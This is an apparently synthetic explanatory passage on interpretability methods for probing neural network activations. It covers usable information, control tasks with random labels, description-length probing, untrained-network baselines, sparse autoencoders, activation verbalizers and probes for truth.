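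Even if a sentence and its encoding carry the same information, we can still ask how much of it comes from the context around a word. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For example, fastText gives "love" the same numbers in "love is blind", where it is a noun, and in "they love music", where it is a verb.

They trained deep probes on BERT's activations and on the control in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than the control in only five languages, and by less than 9% in each. For dependency labels, which state how a word relates grammatically to another (for example, as its subject or object), BERT did better in every language, but the largest gain was 12%, in English.

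These percentages are shares of the labels' total entropy, which makes the gains look smaller than they were. The English dependency labels had 4.48 bits of entropy. The control, which used the word alone, left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the remaining uncertainty.

Some of the measured gains were negative. For Turkish parts of speech, BERT came out 0.13 bits behind the fastText control. The true gain in mutual information can't be negative, because BERT's activation determines the word, and the word determines its fastText embedding. But each measured gain is the difference between the losses of two imperfect probes. Each loss gives only a lower bound on mutual information, and the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the true gain. With limited training data, the BERT probe fell further short of its best possible performance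 than the control probe did. These 2020 results therefore reflect both how well the probes could exploit BERT's activations and what those activations contained. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed an exact account of how easy information is to extract.

### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics but drew a different conclusion. Suppose a program gives every possible sentence its own whole number. That number has the same mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's activations do, yet BERT's activations are far more useful. They argued that probing should therefore not aim to estimate mutual information. A network processes its input in ways that make some properties easier to read, and probes can measure this effect.

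A small cipher makes the point. A message $z$ is 1 for "attack" or 0 for "retreat", with equal probability. The sender picks a random key $k$, also 0 or 1, and transmits $c$, which is the message itself if the key is 0 and its opposite if the key is 1. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, one holding $c$ and the other $k$. Four cases are possible, all equally likely:

| Encrypted message $c$ | Key $k$ | Message $z$ |
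|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (retreat) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (attack) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (attack) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (retreat) |

The two neurons together determine the message, so the activation carries the full 1 bit of information about it. But a linear probe can't extract any of that information. Each neuron is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever message the sender chose, and no weighted sum of the two predicts the message better on average than ignoring both. The best linear probe sets its weights to zero and always reads 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit.

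If the next layer computes $c + k - 2ck$, the result equals $z$ in all four rows, so a linear probe on the new neuron obtains the whole bit. The extra layer adds no information about the message, but it puts the existing information into a form that a linear probe can use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that captures this difference. One first chooses a class $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted decoders, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the lowest average loss that its members can reach or approach:

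$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(z \mid h)\right].$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the lowest average loss for decoders in the same class when they receive no activation. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid h).$$

The class must include decoders that ignore the activation, which ensures that usable information is never negative. A linear probe can ignore the activation by setting its weights to zero and reporting the base rate, so for linear probes $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the ordinary entropy $H(Z)$. The information that linear probes can use is therefore exactly the entropy minus the loss of the best linear probe, which is also a lower bound on mutual information. In the cipher, linear probes can use 0 bits at the first layer and 1 bit at the second. If the class includes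 every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information, which is 1 bit at both layers.

The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, a common encryption method. With unlimited computing power, someone who knew the public key could recover the original text, so the encrypted and original texts have the same mutual information with, say, the topic of the document. But people and learning algorithms find it much easier to identify the topic from the original. Decryption creates usable information, and so can a layer of a neural network. The linear probes that Alain and Bengio trained on ResNet-50 did better at later layers because the network had made more of the information about the image's class available to a linear probe, although the total could not have increased.

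This definition limits the decoder but not the number of labelled examples available for training it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the earlier analysis by limiting the examples instead. They measure how much the activations improve the predictions of a learner that starts with a prior and updates it on a fixed number of examples. The result can be negative, because a learner with few examples may fit chance patterns. With very little data, predictions from BERT's activations were worse than a simple estimate of how common each label was. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches usable information for the class of models the learner can consider.

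### What the activation adds to a baseline

Usable information also gives a better way to compare an activation with a simple baseline, such as the identity of a word. The usual method is to train a probe on each and subtract the baseline's score from the activation's. Hewitt and colleagues describe a case where this fails, in which an activation encodes the part of speech only for words where it is ambiguous, such as "love". Most words are not ambiguous, so the baseline probe would score higher and the difference would be negative, even though the activation holds exactly the information the baseline lacks.

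In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline $b$. One also receives the activation, while the other receives zeros in its place. The difference in their losses estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z \mid b) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid b) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid b, h).$$

Hewitt and colleagues compared simple subtraction with conditional probing, using linear probes on ELMo, a language model with two layers above its context-free word layer. For parts of speech, subtraction gave the first of these layers an advantage of 0.20 bits over the baseline and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline came from information that the word already supplied. Part-of-speech information had also seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve such layers, but conditional probing showed that the context-dependent part persisted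 much deeper into the network. Conditional probing did not change the trend for the sentiment of film reviews.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that decoders reach from a simple description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, which no probe on the activations can exceed. Garg then asks how much of the gap between them the probe covers. Applied to well-known probes, the method gives very different verdicts:

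| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Othello discs as black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello discs as mine, yours or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or income level | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Location of places in New York City ($R^2$) | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |

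The scores are accuracies except in the last row, which gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. The Othello floor comes from knowing which player placed each disc but not which discs later flipped. The linear probe for black and white discs scores below this floor, but the probe for "mine" and "yours" scores far above it. The probes for users' attributes add almost nothing to what can be predicted from the words of the conversations, which were role-plays written to reveal those attributes.

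A score can be lower on new data because the gap between floor and ceiling is smaller, even if the network represents the feature just as well. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task whose ceiling can be calculated exactly. On a different kind of data, the gain from conditional probing for one quantity in the calculation fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the gap between floor and ceiling, estimated with the same linear decoder, shrank from 0.62 to 0.33. The network recovered about 95% of what was available in both cases.

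The floor also depends on the choice of decoder. For places around the world, letter sequences in the name alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.61, and the published probes covered 63% to 77% of the remaining gap. But a decoder that had memorized an atlas could find a city from its name, which would raise the floor almost to its maximum and leave little for the activations to add.

### A fact about the network or about the observer?

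The claim "this layer carries information about horses" is incomplete if it refers to usable information. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation make sense only relative to a model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Claims about usable information must also specify a class of decoders. In the cipher, the two neurons provide no usable information to a linear probe but one full bit to a probe that can multiply their values.

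*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the structure in data as dependent on the observer's computing power. For example, a short program can generate a sequence of digits that looks random to any observer with realistic computing resources who doesn't know the starting value.

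Usable information depends on the class of decoders, but it is still objective. In the same way, sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and both are facts about sugar. Once two researchers agree on a class of decoders, the network and the data determine how much information that class can use. The researchers' opinions affect only the choice of class, which is hard to justify.

In the review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ideas of representation: a state may carry information, carry it in a usable form, or actually affect what the system does. They stress that information is usable only relative to some decoder. One could say that your retina represents objects for you, because your brain can decode its signals, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. They do not think studies of usability can settle which decoder is right. Linear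 decoding may be too strict a test, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. It may also be too lenient, because a real neuron typically connects to only a small share of the others and so may not be able to read every direction.

Allowing every decoder does not solve this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a method that matches a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

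Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the class of decoders mathematically. Two networks can have different activations at the final layer and still give identical outputs, because their output weights compensate for the difference. Under standard assumptions, an invertible linear transformation and a shift turn one network's activations into the other's. A suitable class of probes should be able to read the same things from both. Lee and Kondor prove that, among classes whose scoring functions form a finite-dimensional space, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are the degree 1 case. This rules out many arbitrary choices but leaves the degree open, and the result in the cipher example depends on whether the degree is 1 or 2. The argument also applies only to the final layer.

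I find it more convincing to take the decoder from the network.

 

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues propose that a probe should have the same form as the part of the network that receives the activations. The final layer of a language model is usually linear, so a linear probe suits the activations that feed it. Earlier in a transformer, attention heads combine information from several words, calculating how much weight each word should give to every other. The researchers therefore built a probe in the form of an attention head and trained it to predict a sentence's grammatical tree.

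English sentences carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their grammatical trees, and the attention probe could extract up to 28.0 of them from BERT. A more restricted probe, modelled on earlier work, extracted only 23. Usable information measured with the attention probe shows what the network's own components could extract, but not whether they do extract it. Pimentel and colleagues also examined the weights that BERT's trained attention heads compute, and found that no single head's weights closely resembled a grammatical tree.

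## Could the probe supply the answer itself?

A probe learns from labels that a researcher supplies, so it may learn something the network never did. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a language model's activations to predict whether each word names an animal. If the activations merely identify the word, the probe can learn from the labels that "horse", "cow" and "trout" are animals and that "saddle" is not. Testing the probe on new sentences will not expose this, because most of their words also appeared in training, so the probe can score well even if nothing in the network groups animals together.

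### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this kind of memorizing. They trained probes to read 45 parts of speech from the first context-dependent layer of ELMo. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. If "horse" got the tag "adverb", every "horse" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb.

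ELMo could not have learned these tags, because they did not exist until Hewitt and Liang assigned them at random. A probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
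| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags but by more than 21 points on random tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made them more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one large hidden layer got 92.3% of the real answers right and 93.0% of the random ones.

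The larger probes also made different mistakes. In "Environmental Systems Co.", they tended to label "Systems" a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular because it is part of a company's name. Linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes picked up signs of "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them. The network itself need not have combined them.

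Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes each word's identity easier to read. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

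Pimentel and colleagues objected that random tags look nothing like language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best possible model just memorizes each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe, based on prompting the language model, that got 74% of random tags right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that success on a control task need not come from the probe alone. This seems right, since a probe can't look up a word's tag unless it can identify the word from the activation. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorize and how easily it can identify the word.

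Researchers can adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched (copied into another run). Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

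### The cost of an answer

A probe may reach the same accuracy on random tags as on real ones but have to learn far more to do so. A rule such as "words ending in -ly are usually adverbs" covers many words at once, whereas the probe has to memorize random tags word by word. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure based on this difference in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

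Description length can be explained with two people who both have the activations. Only one of them has the labels, and that person must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If both also have the same trained probe, the number of bits needed is the probe's cross-entropy loss summed over the whole dataset. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the sender has to send that too. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send the labels and the probe.

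Voita and Titov estimate it in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, with a discount for weights that need little precision. The online code avoids sending the weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe, and both people train the same probe on it. They use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels remain. With $K$ possible labels, $t_1$ labels in the first block and $S$ blocks in all, the length is

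$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{their activations}),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early, so its code is short.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives the length of the online code in thousands of bits. A code that ignored the activations and treated all 45 tags as equally likely would need more than 5,000.

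| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the word layer the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but the real tags had a shorter description length in all ten. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe. At the first context layer it left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

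Researchers who measure description length don't need to search for a probe of the right size. But the result still depends on the kind of probe, as usable information does, and also on the number of labelled examples.

Another approach uses no trained probe. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, calculate the smallest number of dimensions a random slice of the activation space can have while a flat boundary can still separate two classes. They applied this to a model working step by step through nested true-or-false expressions. The two possible values of a sub-expression became easiest to separate just before the model wrote the value down. They then became hard to separate again, except for a smaller peak in separability when the model needed the value later. Ordinary linear probes stayed accurate long after the first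 peak, so their accuracy gave little sign of when the model was working on the value.

### Untrained networks

Random labels test whether a probe can memorize, but they do not show whether the network had to learn anything for the probe to succeed. Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo with untrained context layers. A linear probe on it got 96.3% of the real part-of-speech tags right, less than a percentage point below the result for the trained layers, with a selectivity of 20.6. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to show that the activations encode a property. They may, but activations can encode a property that the network did not learn to encode in training.

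This version kept ELMo's trained word layer, which partly explains its success. Voita and Titov used a similar network, with random weights above the word layer, and compared it with the word layer alone and the fully trained network on labelling phrases. Probes scored 76% on the word layer, 78% on the random network and 86% on the trained one. The online codes took 1,149, 1,081 and 570 thousand bits respectively. Context helped the random network only slightly, which was clearer from the code lengths than from the accuracies.

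An untrained layer can also make information easier to read. Recall the cipher in which one neuron holds the encrypted message $c$ and another the key $k$, and a linear probe can't recover the message at all. Suppose the next layer passes both values on and adds a neuron whose weights were set by chance:

$$n = \max(0,\ 0.7c + 0.4k - 0.5).$$

A linear probe can now compute $2c + k - 5n$, which equals the message in every case:

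| $c$ | $k$ | $n$ | $2c + k - 5n$ | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (retreat) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (attack) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 (attack) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 (retreat) |

The neuron responds nonlinearly to its inputs, and the probe's training found weights that exploit this, even though the neuron has learned nothing about ciphers. Some random neurons would not help, but a layer with many of them will almost certainly include one that does.

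Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, apply a general version of this argument to probing. Let $z(x)$ be one or more quantities that depend on the input $x$, such as the position of a horse in a picture. Let $f_{\text{rand}}(x)$ be the outputs of $d$ random neurons whose dot products, as $d$ grows, approach a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. The quantities must vary smoothly enough with the input, in a sense that the kernel defines. Then for any error $\epsilon > 0$ and any probability of failure $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a width beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, some matrix $W$ satisfies

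$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert W f_{\text{rand}}(x) - z(x)\rVert^2\right] \leq \epsilon.$$

A wide enough random network therefore lets a linear probe read almost any smooth property of the input. The result comes from the theory of "random features", where a feature is the output of a random neuron. The proposition does not specify how wide the network must be. It guarantees only that suitable probe weights exist, but a researcher with few labelled examples might not find them.

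Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to see how much width this takes. They drew pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small network. They left some copies of the network with random weights and trained others to make the original pair linearly readable. At a width of about 100 neurons, a linear probe recovered the pair almost perfectly even from the untrained copies.

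### Three further diagnostics

The probe's score did not distinguish the trained and untrained networks, but their activations were structured quite differently. Kutluozen and colleagues say that a network has a linear world model of some factors, such as the positions of objects, if its activations are a linear function of those factors plus a small remainder. Most of the variation in the activations must then come from the factors. The same factors can be linearly readable from a random network's activations even though most of the variation in those activations is unrelated to them. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests to distinguish the two cases.

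Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards, predicting the activations from the factors:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}z(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}.$$

Here $W_{\text{rev}}$ and the constant $\mu$ give the best linear prediction. In an invented example, a layer has seven neurons that vary independently. One holds a horse's horizontal position and has a variance of 1. Another tracks the lighting and has a variance of 4, and the other five track other things and have a variance of 1 each. An ordinary probe can read the position perfectly, but position accounts for only 1 of the 10 units of variance, so $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is 0.1.

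No single factor could score above 0.4 in this layer, because the direction with the most variance accounts for 4 of the 10 units of variance. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that there is a ceiling like this for any set of factors, and they report scores as a share of it. The horse's position scores a quarter of the ceiling.

Spectral concentration measures whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the factors. In the example, the leading direction varies with the lighting, so the score for position is 0. The transfer test involves training a probe under one set of conditions and applying it under another, such as a different drawing style.

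In the simulation, with 1,024 neurons, the untrained network had a reverse predictivity of about 0.2. Ordinary training raised it to 0.78, and training with a penalty on large weights raised it to 0.99. The readout needs large weights to read a factor from a direction in which the activations barely vary, so the penalty favors networks in which the factor accounts for more of the variance. Linear probes read the factors perfectly from both trained networks. Transfer was a less dependable test, since the untrained network came close to the trained ones at large widths.

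For their main test on real vision models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 scenes with four people and two animals each, half in an underwater style and half in a Western one. The factors were the figures' 12 position coordinates. They compared DINOv3-B/16, a model that learned from images without labels, with untrained copies of the same architecture:

| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
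| Ordinary linear probe, $R^2$ | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity, $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its ceiling (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first three rows use the model's summary activation for the whole image, and the last two use the average over its patches. Pretraining clearly made a difference on every measure. Unlike in the simulation, the untrained network did not become almost perfectly readable, even though its activation had 768 numbers. But tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the untrained network's score from 0.33 to 0.66, so the apparent benefit of pretraining depended partly on how the researchers fitted the probe.

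The transfer result is weaker than the correlations suggest, because correlation does not measure errors of scale. Even after Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the predictions for the new style, the pretrained model's $R^2$ was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The untrained model scored 0.01 and 0.02.

All six vision transformers tested on these scenes had higher reverse predictivity than their untrained versions. On photographs of celebrities, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained ones. On two sets of simpler images, though, pretraining improved ordinary probe scores but lowered reverse predictivity. The models had more structure than a random map but fell well short of a linear world model, since no set of factors reached much more than half of its ceiling in any of them.

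Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but Kutluozen and colleagues point out that high scores do not establish one. A network can encode a factor faithfully along a curve and still score low, because the diagnostics detect only linear structure. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which could score low if a researcher coded the days as the numbers 1 to 7.

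The definition is also far stricter than most claims about representation. A general-purpose vision model has to encode thousands of things, so the position of a horse can't account for most of the variance in its activations. A low reverse score therefore undermines the stronger claim that a horse direction is one of the main axes along which the model organizes images, but it doesn't show that the direction is spurious.

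### Autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder doesn't use a researcher's labels, so it can't memorize them. But it too can produce convincing results from an untrained network, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights.

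Heap and colleagues judged the results with a common automatic test. A separate language model receives texts in which a latent fires and writes an explanation of what the latent responds to. It then receives texts with some words marked and predicts from the explanation whether the marked words make the latent fire. In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance when they fed a trained model new random noise for every word, even when a word was repeated.

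The latents still differed between random and trained models. In random models they tended to fire on one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes their explanations easy to write and check. In trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of words, and some of these also had accurate explanations. One, for example, fired on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that the latents reflect anything learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models.

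Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomized the autoencoder. They fixed its decoder directions or its encoder weights at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with individual latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using latents to edit the model's knowledge.

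Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew all 3,200 true directions and could compare the latents with them. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real data, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth type recovered 43%.

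### Readers that answer in words

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. They feed an activation from one language model, the target, into a second model, the verbalizer, which answers a question such as "What country is this person from?" The verbalizer is far more capable than a linear probe and already contains a great deal of information about the world, so it has more ways to produce the answer without gaining any new information about the target.

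Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether these tools reveal anything that a researcher could not learn from the target's input. They began with a standard benchmark of factual questions, such as the currency of a country. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT, a trained verbalizer, answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes, which needs no training, answered 38%. The same Llama model also answered 64% correctly when it received the original text instead of activations.

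The activations might still have supplied the answers, so Li and colleagues tested another way a verbalizer could succeed. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. Given activations from every position, this two-step method matched LIT on most question types. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion.

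Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people with made-up countries, foods and games, and teaching these facts to the target but not to the verbalizer. Both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the facts. In another version, they gave invented people real-world attributes that did not fit the usual associations of their names. The verbalizer's answers matched those associations better than they matched what the target had learned.

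They also taught the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A faithful verbalizer should not have found these facts in the target's activations, but LIT named the right food 45% of the time and the right country 12% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain the 12% but is much less likely to explain the 45%.

Work published in 2026 supports part of this criticism. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes verbalizers trained to recover the source text, without any questions. After further training on preferred outputs, a small verbalizer scored 0.409 on questions about Llama's activations, compared with 0.374 for a reader of the same size trained on questions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) studied verbalizers that answer free-form questions about activations. They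 report that text inversion makes these verbalizers hard to evaluate and that the verbalizers also give vague and invented answers. Their improvements to training increased the verbalizers' capabilities only marginally.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders add a check on the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train a verbalizer together with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description alone. A description that leaves out too much will produce a poor reconstruction. But a good reconstruction doesn't rule out text inversion, because an activation depends on the text that came before it, and an accurate summary of that text may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*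 (2026), both models begin by training on such summaries, written by Claude.

Tests described in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provide a better reply. Researchers trained copies of a language model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Three copies, each with a different word, processed the same text, and a verbalizer trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each. Text inversion and the verbalizer's general knowledge can't explain the differences, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three copies.

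Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of each altered copy and verbalized the difference. This recovered the secret word for most copies. These experiments show that verbalizers can convey information from inside a model that is not in the model's input, but not that any particular description does so.

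If a verbalizer doesn't mention something, that isn't good evidence that it's absent, either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what a verbalizer can put into words, and reports that fine-tuned verbalizers can have blind spots for particular concepts.

### Which baseline rules out what

Each baseline keeps part of the experiment the same and removes one possible source of a good score:

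| Alternative explanation | Baseline | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorized a label for each word | The same probe with a random label for each word | Much lower accuracy or a much longer code on random labels |
| The probe detected only an activation's position in the text | Real labels shuffled among activations at the same position | Higher scores on the unshuffled labels |
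| The architecture makes the feature readable without training | The same network with random weights | A clear advantage for the trained network |
| The autoencoder would look good with random directions | An autoencoder with parts fixed at random | A clear advantage for the fully trained autoencoder |
| The verbalizer answered from the input text | The text without activations, or the same text in differently trained targets | Better answers with activations, or answers that change with the target |
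| The verbalizer answered from its own knowledge | A target that knows facts the verbalizer does not, and the reverse | Correct answers only when the target knows the facts |

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) adds a simple check for readers that rank possible answers. The check swaps in a different activation while keeping the answers fixed. If the ranking stays the same, the reader is not using the activation.

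If a probe scores equally well on a trained and an untrained network, its score is no evidence that the trained network learned the feature. The feature may still be readable from the trained network, and the network may even use it. If the probe scores better on the trained network, training made something easier to read, but that might be a correlated feature, such as saddles when the probe is meant to detect horses.

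## Which of several correlated features does the reading track?

A probe trained to detect horses may respond to saddles instead. Its readings are then spurious, meaning that they depend on something merely correlated with the feature. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels. If all the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, the classifier can succeed by distinguishing grass from sand. It may then mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

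Only examples on which two features disagree can show which one a probe tracks. Testing on more photographs of the same kind won't reveal this. If the features agree on every example, their labels are identical, so accuracy, description length and usable information are the same for both. If they agree on 95% of examples, a probe that perfectly tracks the wrong one still scores 95%.

Much of the research on this problem concerns probes for truth, which has many correlates. In simple statements about cities, one of them is whether the place and the country belong together:

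| Statement | True? | Place and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | No |

A probe trained only on statements without "not" could have learned the feature in either column. If it learned the one in the right-hand column, it will get every negated statement wrong.

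### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test on Azaria and Mitchell's method. They used small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, with true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. They trained each probe on all the topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, which looks like good evidence that the probes had found something general.

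The original statements contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann added some, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true. The results for scientific facts were as follows:

| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
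| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The probes in the right-hand column had an easier task because their training data included 550 negated statements about companies, as well as the original versions of the facts in the test. They still did little better than chance.

These probes scored below 50% on negated facts, whereas a probe that had merely lost the signal would score about 50%. The low scores are in the direction expected of a probe for matching, but a pure matching probe would have scored close to zero, so these probes probably tracked some mixture of properties.

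Negations remove only one correlate of truth. Researchers who train a probe with labels need statements whose truth people have already settled, and for such statements truth coincides with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and commonly believed", "true and can be easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community", among others. Errors in the labels make the problem worse, because where the labels follow common belief instead of the truth, a probe for common belief will outscore a probe for truth. For example, the dataset listed as a fact that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable.

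### Probes that learn without labels

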